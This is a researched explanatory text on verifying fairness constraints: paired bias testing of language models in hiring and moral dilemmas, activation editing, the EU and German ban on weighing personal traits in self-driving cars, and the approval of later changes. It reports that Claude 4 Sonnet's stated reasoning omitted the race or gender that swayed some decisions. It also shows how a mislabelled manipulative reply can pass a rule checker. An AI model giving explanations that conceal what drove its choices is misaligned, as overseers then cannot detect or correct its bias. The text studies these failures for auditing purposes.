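All the figures for groups A and B depend on a record of who belongs to which group. If the city deleted that record everywhere, the program would still visit 80% of one group and 20% of the other, but nobody could measure the gap. The city can keep the record for audits without giving it to the program.

A program may sometimes need the variable to correct a biased input. Urban and colleagues cite a US health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, and falsely rated Black patients as healthier than other patients who were equally sick. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the health system has spent $10,000 on the white patient and $7,000 on the Black patient. A program that offers extra help to anyone whose care cost at least $8,000 would help only the white patient, yet it satisfies the independence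 constraint because patients with the same costs get the same decision.

If Black patients' costs are always 30% lower than those of equally ill white patients, the designers can correct the error by lowering the threshold for Black patients to $5,600. Equally ill patients then get the same decision, but the program violates the independence constraint because it helps a Black patient with costs of $7,000 and not a white patient with the same costs. A direct measure of illness would be a better repair where one exists, since the program could then treat equally ill patients alike without using race.

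Urban and colleagues also describe a lender that deliberately considers age above a certain threshold, where larger requests are less likely to be approved. The lender could not apply this policy if age were deleted, but the designers can still require that age not affect decisions for younger applicants. If the threshold is 60, they would check that f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for every x and any two ages z and z′ below 60. They would have to justify the rule for older applicants separately.

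## Language models, whose inputs have no fixed list

The proofs described so far all start from a fixed list of inputs. The smart home checks whether there is a fire and whether it is daytime, and a credit classifier reads perhaps 20 facts about a borrower. A language model reads text, and any phrase in the text can act as a new variable. If a hospital adds "the ward is nearly full" to a prompt, it adds an input without changing the program.

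A language model accepts a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 words, far too many for model checking. The boundaries of a variable are also hard to define in text. The independence constraint requires changing one variable while holding the rest fixed, but a résumé can reveal a woman's gender through her first name, the title "Mrs", a pronoun or a sports club. No tool can list every phrase that might reveal it. Drechsler and Plump call it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques.

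### Paired testing

Researchers instead use paired testing, in which they run two prompts that differ in one detail and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to study employers, by sending fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

A single pair with different decisions shows that the model violates the independence constraint, provided the difference isn't due to chance. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers also need to repeat the unchanged prompt and count how often the answer varies.

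Matching pairs cannot prove that the constraint holds. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs all match, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pairs of the same kind would differ. That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, such as prompts for another company or prompts with longer instructions.

An average over many pairs can also hide changed decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its decisions therefore differed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, but the average gap was only (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, because differences in opposite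 directions partly cancel. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, was one of those four. Its gap of 0.14 points corresponds to a difference of about 34 pairs, but each of the 13 newer models gave different decisions in at least 547 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini therefore treated the groups almost equally on average while changing its decision about hundreds of individual applicants. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which should remove most of the chance variation.

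### Hiring details that bring out bias

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this still worked with more realistic hiring prompts. They varied the names on real information technology résumés and kept the instructions against bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

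In the simple test, four models with downloadable weights showed gaps of about 2 points or less between Black and White applicants. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's company description, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

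Both applicants in a pair had the same company description, so the description affected the decision by changing how much race mattered. A single comparison misses this kind of interaction. The gaps were about as large without the phrases about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

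For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the explanations did not expose the bias.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. They averaged the activations for invented scenarios about White people, did the same for scenarios about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited activation is:

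v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if the White average along this direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2 and is otherwise unchanged. They used the same method for gender.

The edit is like giving a classifier the same age for everyone, except that it fixes an internal estimate instead of an input. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions. Removing names would not have hidden this clue to an applicant's race.

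The models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four models with downloadable weights. It also does not prove independence from race, because a model may represent race in ways that a single direction does not capture.

### Which detail changes, and which output

The result of a paired test also depends on which output the tester measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. In all ten combinations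 of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Gao and colleagues had found that most models released since 2024 favoured women for interviews. The two studies used different résumés and partly different models, so they don't contradict each other. But an employer who tested only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay.

The men's and women's résumés also differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated the two effects by testing four of the models on 300 résumés. With identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as recruiters, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The descriptions associated with men raised it in all four models in both roles.

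A model may also miss the detail that the tester changed. When asked which group a résumé suggested, models identified the Native American versions in only 48% of answers. If changing the detail does not affect the decision, that may only mean that the model missed it.

### Wording and inaction

Testers can vary a moral dilemma by keeping the possible outcomes the same and changing only which one happens if nobody acts. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder used this method in 2025 to compare language models with people. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design. In one of its scenarios, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering.

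| If the driver does nothing | Question | Result of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The deer keeps suffering |
| The friend kills the deer | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

Omission bias, a preference for inaction, can be tested with two questions about whether to act, where "yes" to one leads to the same outcome as "no" to the other. A model that consistently prefers one outcome answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it answers "no" to both, it has chosen opposite outcomes, and its answers have only inaction in common. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheung's group found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people, but the group used only 13 pairs of stories and a small number of models.

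Lee and colleagues tested eight models, mostly older ones, on 218 scenarios. The share of scenarios in which a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of scenarios, which is just as inconsistent. The scenarios were unusually difficult because the researchers had selected ones on which five ethical theories, each played by a language model, disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of the full set.

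Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the average rate, but asking it to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again increased the rate.

Cheung's group also found that models often gave the same answer when asked whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated this in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million runs. A model's answer to a yes-or-no question may be biased toward a particular word, toward the option printed first or last, or toward agreeing with the question. Huang separated these effects by reversing the question and the order of the options, and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

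On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 from a bias towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only 0.08, so it would pass an ordinary paired test. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with the question. The ordinary test can miss this because "yes" always means agreement in that test, so a bias towards agreeing and a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out.

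All ten models showed some bias of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were also sensitive to a seemingly even more trivial change, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added a detail to each dilemma that, unlike a label, is morally relevant. In a kidnapping dilemma, for example, they made the hostages the decision-maker's family. Across 22 models, most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking a moral rule. Models that followed the rules most strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

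The 132 people in the survey shifted too, but family ties affected them most, whereas explicit statements of the benefits had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the new detail as people did. Designers therefore cannot assume that a model with acceptable decisions will handle a new variable acceptably. A paired test can show that the variable changed a decision, but someone must judge whether that change was justified.

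### Choosing test cases on a limited budget

Testers can rarely run every combination of details a prompt might contain, so they have to choose which ones to test. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing ethical test cases when each test requires a lot of resources. The paper applies the method to simulated power grids, a firefighting drone and a route planner, but not to language models.

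SEED-SET learns a model with two levels. The first predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as the drone's chemical damage to buildings, the fire damage and the risk that the fire will spread. The second predicts how highly a particular stakeholder would rank those results. Both levels use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction for an untested case and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

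SEED-SET chooses the next tests by adding up three quantities: the information a test is expected to provide about the first level, the information expected about the second, and the predicted ranking score. The information terms favour unfamiliar scenarios, and the score favours scenarios that matter to the stakeholder.

The second level learns from comparisons between pairs of results. People would have to make many of these comparisons, so Parashar and colleagues use GPT-4o in their place. They prompt it with a description of the task, the results of two scenarios and the stakeholder's criterion. For the drone, the criterion favours high chemical damage and a high risk of spread, so the search moves towards harmful scenarios.

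SEED-SET produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the methods it was compared with, and covered up to 1.25 times as much of the range of possible scenarios. A model that predicted preferences directly from the scenario did fairly well on a smaller power grid but failed on one with 40 inputs. Changing the evaluator's prompt, its settings or the language model itself made little difference.

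These results do not establish that GPT-4o ranks outcomes as the affected people would, because Parashar and colleagues measured success with formulas they wrote to match the criteria in the prompts. In their one comparison with real data, on people's choice of air travel, the average waiting time in the cases GPT-4o preferred was nearly twice that of the real travellers. Parashar and colleagues attribute this difference to their simulator.

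SEED-SET also assumes that testers know every scenario variable and every relevant measurement in advance. For a hiring model, it could help testers choose among listed names, company descriptions and selection rules, but it could not reveal that an unlisted alumni group mattered.

### Formal Raising

Designers can avoid part of this problem by giving the final choice to a small program with a fixed list of inputs. Drechsler and Plump propose this in Formal Raising. A language model or planner suggests actions, and the program receives a list of true-or-false facts about each one, such as whether it endangers life or involves a deliberate lie. If only one of two actions breaks a hard rule, the program chooses the other. Otherwise, it compares their violations one priority level at a time, as already described. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports a tie, and a person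 can decide or add another property.

In the example of the lie that protects someone from an attacker, the program receives these facts:

| Property | Priority | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | Satisfied | Violated |

The actions already differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie without considering priority 50. Nobody had to write an exception that allows lying to save a life, and the program can still report that the lie violated truthfulness.

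The program can choose only from the actions it receives. If the planner had also included refusing to answer, and refusing put nobody in danger, the refusal would have violated neither property and ranked above the lie.

Hard rules need particular care. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a hard rule so that the program will not discriminate to avoid a minor inconvenience. But protecting life is only a priority in their example, so the program would also endanger someone's life rather than discriminate to save them.

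Designers could find such cases by comparing every ordered pair of possible action descriptions. The eight properties that Drechsler and Plump list allow 2⁸ = 256 descriptions, so there are only 65,536 pairs.

The "raising" in the name refers to using these comparisons during a model's development as well as when it acts. For example, a comparison could become a training example, and a tie could show where the model needs more teaching. Drechsler and Plump have written the comparison program but have only proposed the training process.

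### From a conversation to symbols

The guarantee applies only after something has translated the conversation into true-or-false facts. Drechsler and Plump describe an assistant with two possible replies. One uses misleading emotional pressure, while the other presents the facts, makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the user. Suppose, to extend their example, that the factual reply also discloses a private detail.

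| Property | Priority | Pressuring reply, correctly labelled | Pressuring reply, labelled harmless | Factual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | 70 | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Non-manipulation | 60 | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Privacy | 40 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

With the correct labels, the factual reply wins at priority 70. If the translator labels the manipulative reply as harmless, the two replies tie until priority 40, where the factual reply loses. The program then chooses the manipulative reply, even though it applied every rule correctly.

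The translator would probably be a language model or another trained classifier, so its own inputs would have no fixed list. Designers could test it with pairs of messages that apply the same pressure in different words and should get the same label. But if it misses 1% of manipulative replies, those replies will reach the comparison program with the wrong label.

Some translations, such as identifying a stated choice, are much simpler than recognising manipulation. In another experiment, Huang let models answer moral dilemmas in their own words and used other models to record which option each answer chose. Recording models from two families agreed in 99.3% of cases, although two models can agree on a wrong label.

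The guarantee is stronger when a rule relies on facts that do not have to be inferred from language. One of Drechsler and Plump's rules allows a dangerous action only if a person has authorised it. If "authorised" becomes true only when someone presses an approval button, the system does not have to infer permission from a conversation. Designers can also list in advance which operations count as dangerous, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and prove that the assistant's software blocks each one until someone approves it.

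## A legal ban on weighing personal characteristics

If an automated car cannot avoid endangering someone, German law forbids it to use personal characteristics such as age to decide whom to endanger. Germany put this ban into its traffic law in 2021, and the European Union adopted a version of it in 2022. The ban is an independence constraint that applies only when the car cannot avoid endangering someone, and much of the difficulty lies in that condition.

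### From an ethics rule to EU law

In 2016 the German government appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by former Federal Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) quotes the rules the commission published in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. For unavoidable accidents, rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

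Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car has to endanger one life or another, the system may not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", in Kirchmair's translation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" in "the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life".

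| | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e (2021) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Unavoidable accidents | Unavoidable alternative risk to life | Unavoidable alternative risk to life |
| Forbids | Any distinction | Further weighting | Any weighting |
| Examples of characteristics | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None | None |
| Offsetting one life against others | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

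*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026. It changed some definitions and parts of Annex III, and added an annex on automated valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so the ban keeps its original wording.

A 2022 German decree and the EU regulation also forbid self-driving cars from putting the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside it. Germany issued its decree in response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. The rule is a one-way priority constraint, so a car that always sacrificed its passengers would satisfy it.

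### The ban as a formula

Let x stand for everything the car knows about a situation except people's personal characteristics, and let p stand for those characteristics. The car chooses the manoeuvre f(x, p). Let U(x) be true when every available manoeuvre endangers somebody's life. The ban then becomes:

If U(x), then f(x, p) = f(x, p′) for every p and p′.

U(x) acts as a guard condition. When it is false, the car may use p freely.

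For example, a car cannot stop in time. One person is in front of it and another is in the next lane.

| Person in front | Person in next lane | Program that spares children | Program that brakes in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Stay | Stay |
| Adult | Child | Stay | Stay |
| Child | Adult | **Swerve** | Stay |
| Child | Child | Stay | Stay |

The program that brakes in its lane satisfies the constraint, but the program that spares children violates it because its decision changes when only the people's ages change.

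The formula compares decisions, so it can miss a "weighting" that the law forbids. For example, a program that gives children a bonus too small ever to change a manoeuvre satisfies the formula but still contains a forbidden weighting. An inspector would find the weighting only by reading the code.

### When a risk is unavoidable

Kirchmair's translation of the German ban refers to unavoidable "harm" to human life, but the original, quoted in Kriebitz, Max and Lütge's *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), uses *Gefährdung*, or endangerment. The difference matters because cars distribute small risks long before a crash. Kriebitz and colleagues note that the distance a car keeps from a cyclist or a truck can raise or lower someone's risk. A car that gives a child on the left more room may have to pass closer to a cyclist on the right. On a broad reading, the ban also covers that choice.

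The EU text supports a narrower reading. The ban appears under the heading for emergency operation, which the regulation defines as a response to events that require prompt action. A car that can slow down behind the cyclist also has a way to avoid the risk.

However, the narrow reading leaves a loophole. Two seconds before a possible collision, while the car can still stop, it could drift away from a child and towards an adult. By the time the emergency begins, only the adult is within reach, so the car has no choice left for the ban to govern. Checkers would therefore need to examine the seconds before U(x) becomes true, and to define U(x) by physical facts such as speed and distance. Otherwise, the program could declare an emergency later when a child was present, and so use the child's age for longer.

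### Whether the car may count people

On the most natural reading, the number of people in a group belongs in x, and the car may use it, because it is not a characteristic of anyone in the group. Preventing the car from counting people would require a separate constraint that changing only the number of people at risk never changes the manoeuvre.

Commentators disagree about whether the German act contains a general ban on offsetting victims against one another. Kirchmair finds no such ban in the act, and no explicit duty to save the greater number. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act plausibly follows the Constitutional Court's rulings against offsetting lives, but they want this stated clearly.

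The Ethics Commission could not agree on this either. It cited the court's judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But it also considered how people would choose before knowing whom an accident will involve. Suppose five people will be in the car's path and one beside it, and each of the six is equally likely to be in any of those places. Swerving then lowers each person's chance of being hit from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six have a reason to prefer a car that swerves.

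The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It acknowledged that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in imminent danger, but its experts still disagreed.

Most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity in the country's constitution as a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not rule out such offsetting. A manufacturer that sells cars across Europe could therefore find the same wording interpreted in two different ways.

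### Frailty, size and walking speed

Just after the ban, the EU regulation adds that a car's avoidance strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. A program that minimises expected deaths might score each manoeuvre a as follows:

expected harm of a = Σ qᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a) × wᵢ

Here qᵢ is the chance of hitting person i, hᵢ is the chance that the impact kills them, and wᵢ is the weight the program assigns to their life. If the ban covers only this weighting, w must be the same for everyone. If it forbids any distinction based on personal characteristics, as rule 9 does, q and h must not depend on them either.

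Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car must hit either an 80-year-old with a 30% chance of dying or a 30-year-old with a 10% chance. With equal weights, the expected harm is 0.3 for the 80-year-old and 0.1 for the 30-year-old, so the car hits the 30-year-old. The decision depends on their ages even though the program values both lives equally. It is allowed under the equal-weights reading but violates the independence formula.

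One way to reconcile the two provisions is to treat vulnerability as depending on how someone is travelling. The car could then consider that a pedestrian has no bodywork for protection, but not that the pedestrian is 80. Elsewhere, the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as its examples of vulnerable road users. Wheelchair users would remain a hard case, because the regulation lists them among road users alongside cyclists, but a wheelchair also indicates someone's physical constitution, which rule 9 names as a forbidden ground.

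The same question could soon arise outside Europe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June. Under the draft, as described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a car that cannot avoid a collision must aim to reduce its severity. The severity depends partly on the frailty of the person hit.

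Height and walking speed can be proxies for personal characteristics, since a short person may be a child and a slow one may be old or disabled. But the car cannot ignore either measurement. It needs walking speed, for example, to predict where a person will be. In two seconds, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres, while someone walking at 0.5 metres per second covers 1 metre.

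The law can even require size as an input. Under the 2026 rules for valet parking, a car must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect and react to. Testers place this object behind curves and on ramps to see whether the car stops.

A workable compromise would let size and speed affect the car's estimate of where a person will be, but not the value it places on avoiding them. Engineers could test this with two simulated people who differ in height but have the same path, the same chance of being hit and the same predicted injury. The car should choose the same manoeuvre for both.

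### Why the car still needs to recognise children

A manufacturer could comply with the ban by removing the variable "child" from the car, which would guarantee that the car never favours a child in an emergency. But a car that cannot tell children from adults may be less likely to slow down near a playground, which could cause more emergencies. Suppose a child runs into the road 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h, it needs 19 metres and hits the child at about 29 km/h.

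The regulation requires cars to anticipate the movements of vulnerable road users, including those hidden from view, and to adapt to safety risks. Slowing down near children does this without shifting the danger to someone else. The same variable must therefore be available for one decision and blocked from another:

| Decision | May the car use "child"? |
|---|---|
| How fast to drive past a playground | Yes |
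| Whether a pedestrian is likely to run into the road | Yes in normal driving, but open to dispute in an emergency |
| Which of two people to endanger | No |

Engineers could put planning and emergency decisions in separate units. The planning unit would use the label "child" to set the speed. The emergency unit would receive only positions, speeds and predicted paths.

Information about the child could still reach the emergency unit. One way is through the car's speed, because the car may be travelling slowly after the planning unit detected a child. The formula allows this because speed is part of x. Testers therefore have to start both runs at the beginning of the emergency, with the car at the same speed and position. If they compared two whole drives, one past a child and one past an adult, they would find differences that the law permits.

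Predicted paths are more troublesome. If the car expects children to move less predictably, it will give them a wider range of possible paths, and the emergency unit can use the width of that range to identify who is probably a child. Engineers could switch to predictions that ignore age once an emergency begins, but these would be somewhat less accurate. They would not have to do this under the equal-weights reading, because the child's age would affect only q.

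### What manufacturers have to show

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, publishes voluntary guidance on complying with the regulation. The main guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), explains many of the requirements, but its entry for the paragraph containing the ban reads "No guidance included in this document as regards this paragraph." An addendum on testing, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich et al., 2025), has the same entry.

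The general requirements for documentation still apply. As the 2024 guidance explains, a manufacturer has to supply:

- a list of every input variable, with its working range and a description of how it affects the car's behaviour;
- a diagram of the driving system's units and the signals that pass between them;
- a description of how the car behaves in emergencies;
- a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risks.

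The approval authority then judges whether this evidence is correct and complete. According to the 2025 addendum, it checks samples of the evidence and runs its own tests on tracks and in real traffic. The manufacturer keeps its confidential analyses but must let the authority inspect them.

For "child", the manufacturer might write that the variable lowers the car's speed and has no effect on whom the car endangers. For a small emergency unit, tools that prove independence could in principle establish the claim about endangerment for every x in which U(x) is true. Spot checks and track tests cover only the situations that testers chose.

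The diagram could sometimes replace much of a proof. If it shows that the emergency unit receives neither "child" nor the camera images, inspectors would only need to confirm that the diagram matches the software and examine the signals that do reach the unit, such as predicted paths. This fails if the car uses one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering, because there is no separate unit to inspect. The authority could still ask for paired simulations of the same emergency with only p changed.

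Overall safety figures would not help detect violations of the ban. The regulation suggests, as one possible target, no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Two fleets could meet this target with the same number of deaths even if one always spared the younger person.

Crash records would show little more. The car must record when and why an emergency operation began, along with the car's position and software version, but it does not have to record how it classified the people around it. Investigators would probably have to reconstruct the scene and rerun the software.

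Even a complete proof would not cover any effect of age on detection. If the cameras detect children less reliably than adults, the car will endanger children more often, even though its emergency unit gives age no weight.

### Objections to the German act, and the case for a simple ban

Kriebitz and colleagues conclude that the German act does not handle unavoidable accidents well. It doesn't define "personal characteristics" and gives less detail than the Ethics Commission did. They ask what a car should do if it must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. Breaking a traffic rule may not be a personal characteristic in the way that age and gender are, in which case the ban would not prevent the car from favoring the person obeying the law. They do not want manufacturers to settle such questions, because companies lack the moral legitimacy.

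They also see the act as a proof of concept for vehicles in designated areas, so they do not think the gaps are urgent yet. The EU has been similarly cautious. It originally limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and has begun to lift that limit only for valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

Kirchmair mainly objects that the act avoids the question of whether the number of lives at stake should count. States have a duty to protect life, and Kirchmair argues that this gives them a reason to minimise deaths, perhaps even by offsetting some lives against others. In surveys, most participants agree that a car should save five people even if one other person dies as a result. One of these surveys, the Moral Machine experiment, put such dilemmas to more than two million people online. Kirchmair accepts that surveys alone cannot settle the question, and warns against borrowing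 answers from criminal law. A court that excuses a driver for a split-second choice is deciding afterwards whether to punish one person, whereas a programmer chooses in advance for everyone.

There is still a good case for a simple prohibition. It does not require anyone to decide whose life is worth more, and engineers can test it by changing one fact at a time. It also removes one reason to collect intrusive data. Lundgren's car needed a family database to recognise grandmothers, but a car barred from treating them differently in an emergency would not need the database for that purpose.

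Most of the objections concern what the ban leaves out, and legislators could keep the ban and add to it. With a list of forbidden characteristics, like the one in rule 9, engineers would know what belongs in p. To protect the jaywalker, legislators would add "is breaking a traffic rule" to that list. They would need a separate rule for whether a car should save five people instead of one, because no list of personal characteristics can settle that question.

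## Approving later changes and proving compliance to outsiders

Under the driving rules, an authority approves a car before it goes on sale, but the car's software keeps changing afterwards. When a provider adds an input, the regulator has to decide whether the old approval still covers the new version. A provider can get approval for f and then sell f′ if changes never need a new approval, but providers will put off useful improvements if every change needs one.

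Suppose a hospital triage system uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature to mark each arriving patient as urgent or not. Its provider now wants to add oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In both the European Union and the United States, how this change is approved depends largely on whether the provider planned it when it first sought approval.

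### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets those requirements. If a later change is a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

*Article 3*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's definitions, classes a change to a system already on the market as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it also affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold, requiring only that a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after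 their sale, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and the assessment covered them.

The recital's exception covers changes a system makes by learning on its own, so it does not clearly apply when an engineer connects an oxygen sensor. But the definition excludes any change that the provider planned, whether a person or the software makes it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, works through a similar case. A retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, then feeds it attendance records and video recordings and also uses it for promotions. This is probably a substantial modification, because both the data and the purpose are new. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest year of applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for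 the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off alters no code, but it can change the risk. When the paper came out in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the provider should plan for the earlier date even if its software is also a medical device.

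Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as the test for substantial modification, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, points out that the regulation does not explain which changes count. Awkwardly, a triage system sold in early 2027 could stay exempt without oxygen saturation as an input, but lose the exemption if that input were added. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

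### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a future change together with the original medical device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has three parts:

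- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The manufacturer has to set the pass marks for the tests in advance. If the change matches the description and the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release the update without another submission.

The December 2024 text of the FDA's guidance allows a plan to cover "limited modifications related to new types of inputs" and gives a patient's age as an example. The change must be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer could therefore name oxygen saturation in its plan, but "any further vital signs that prove useful" would probably be too vague.

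The FDA gives hypothetical examples of which changes need a new submission. One device analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan covers additional phones with good enough cameras. The manufacturer can add two such phones without a new submission, but not a heat-sensing camera, which the plan doesn't mention. Another device warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer can retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as planned. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability.

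In a third example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but has to submit again to the FDA because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

### The triage system under both regimes

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the oxygen sensor, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk requirements are in force and that the system counts as a medical device in the United States.

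| What the provider did | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Planned the new input, and the new version passes the planned tests | Probably not a substantial modification | No new submission |
| Planned only to retrain the system on the four existing signs | Substantial if the new input affects compliance | New submission if the input could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Planned the new input but then used different tests | Open to dispute, since the assessment covered other tests | New submission likely |
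| Used the new input, without planning to, to forecast who will get worse overnight | Substantial, because the purpose has changed | New submission |

Planning ahead helps providers under both the FDA's system and the AI Act, but the FDA asks for a short list of specific changes. CERRE points out that under the AI Act, providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition lets them make more changes later without repeating the assessment.

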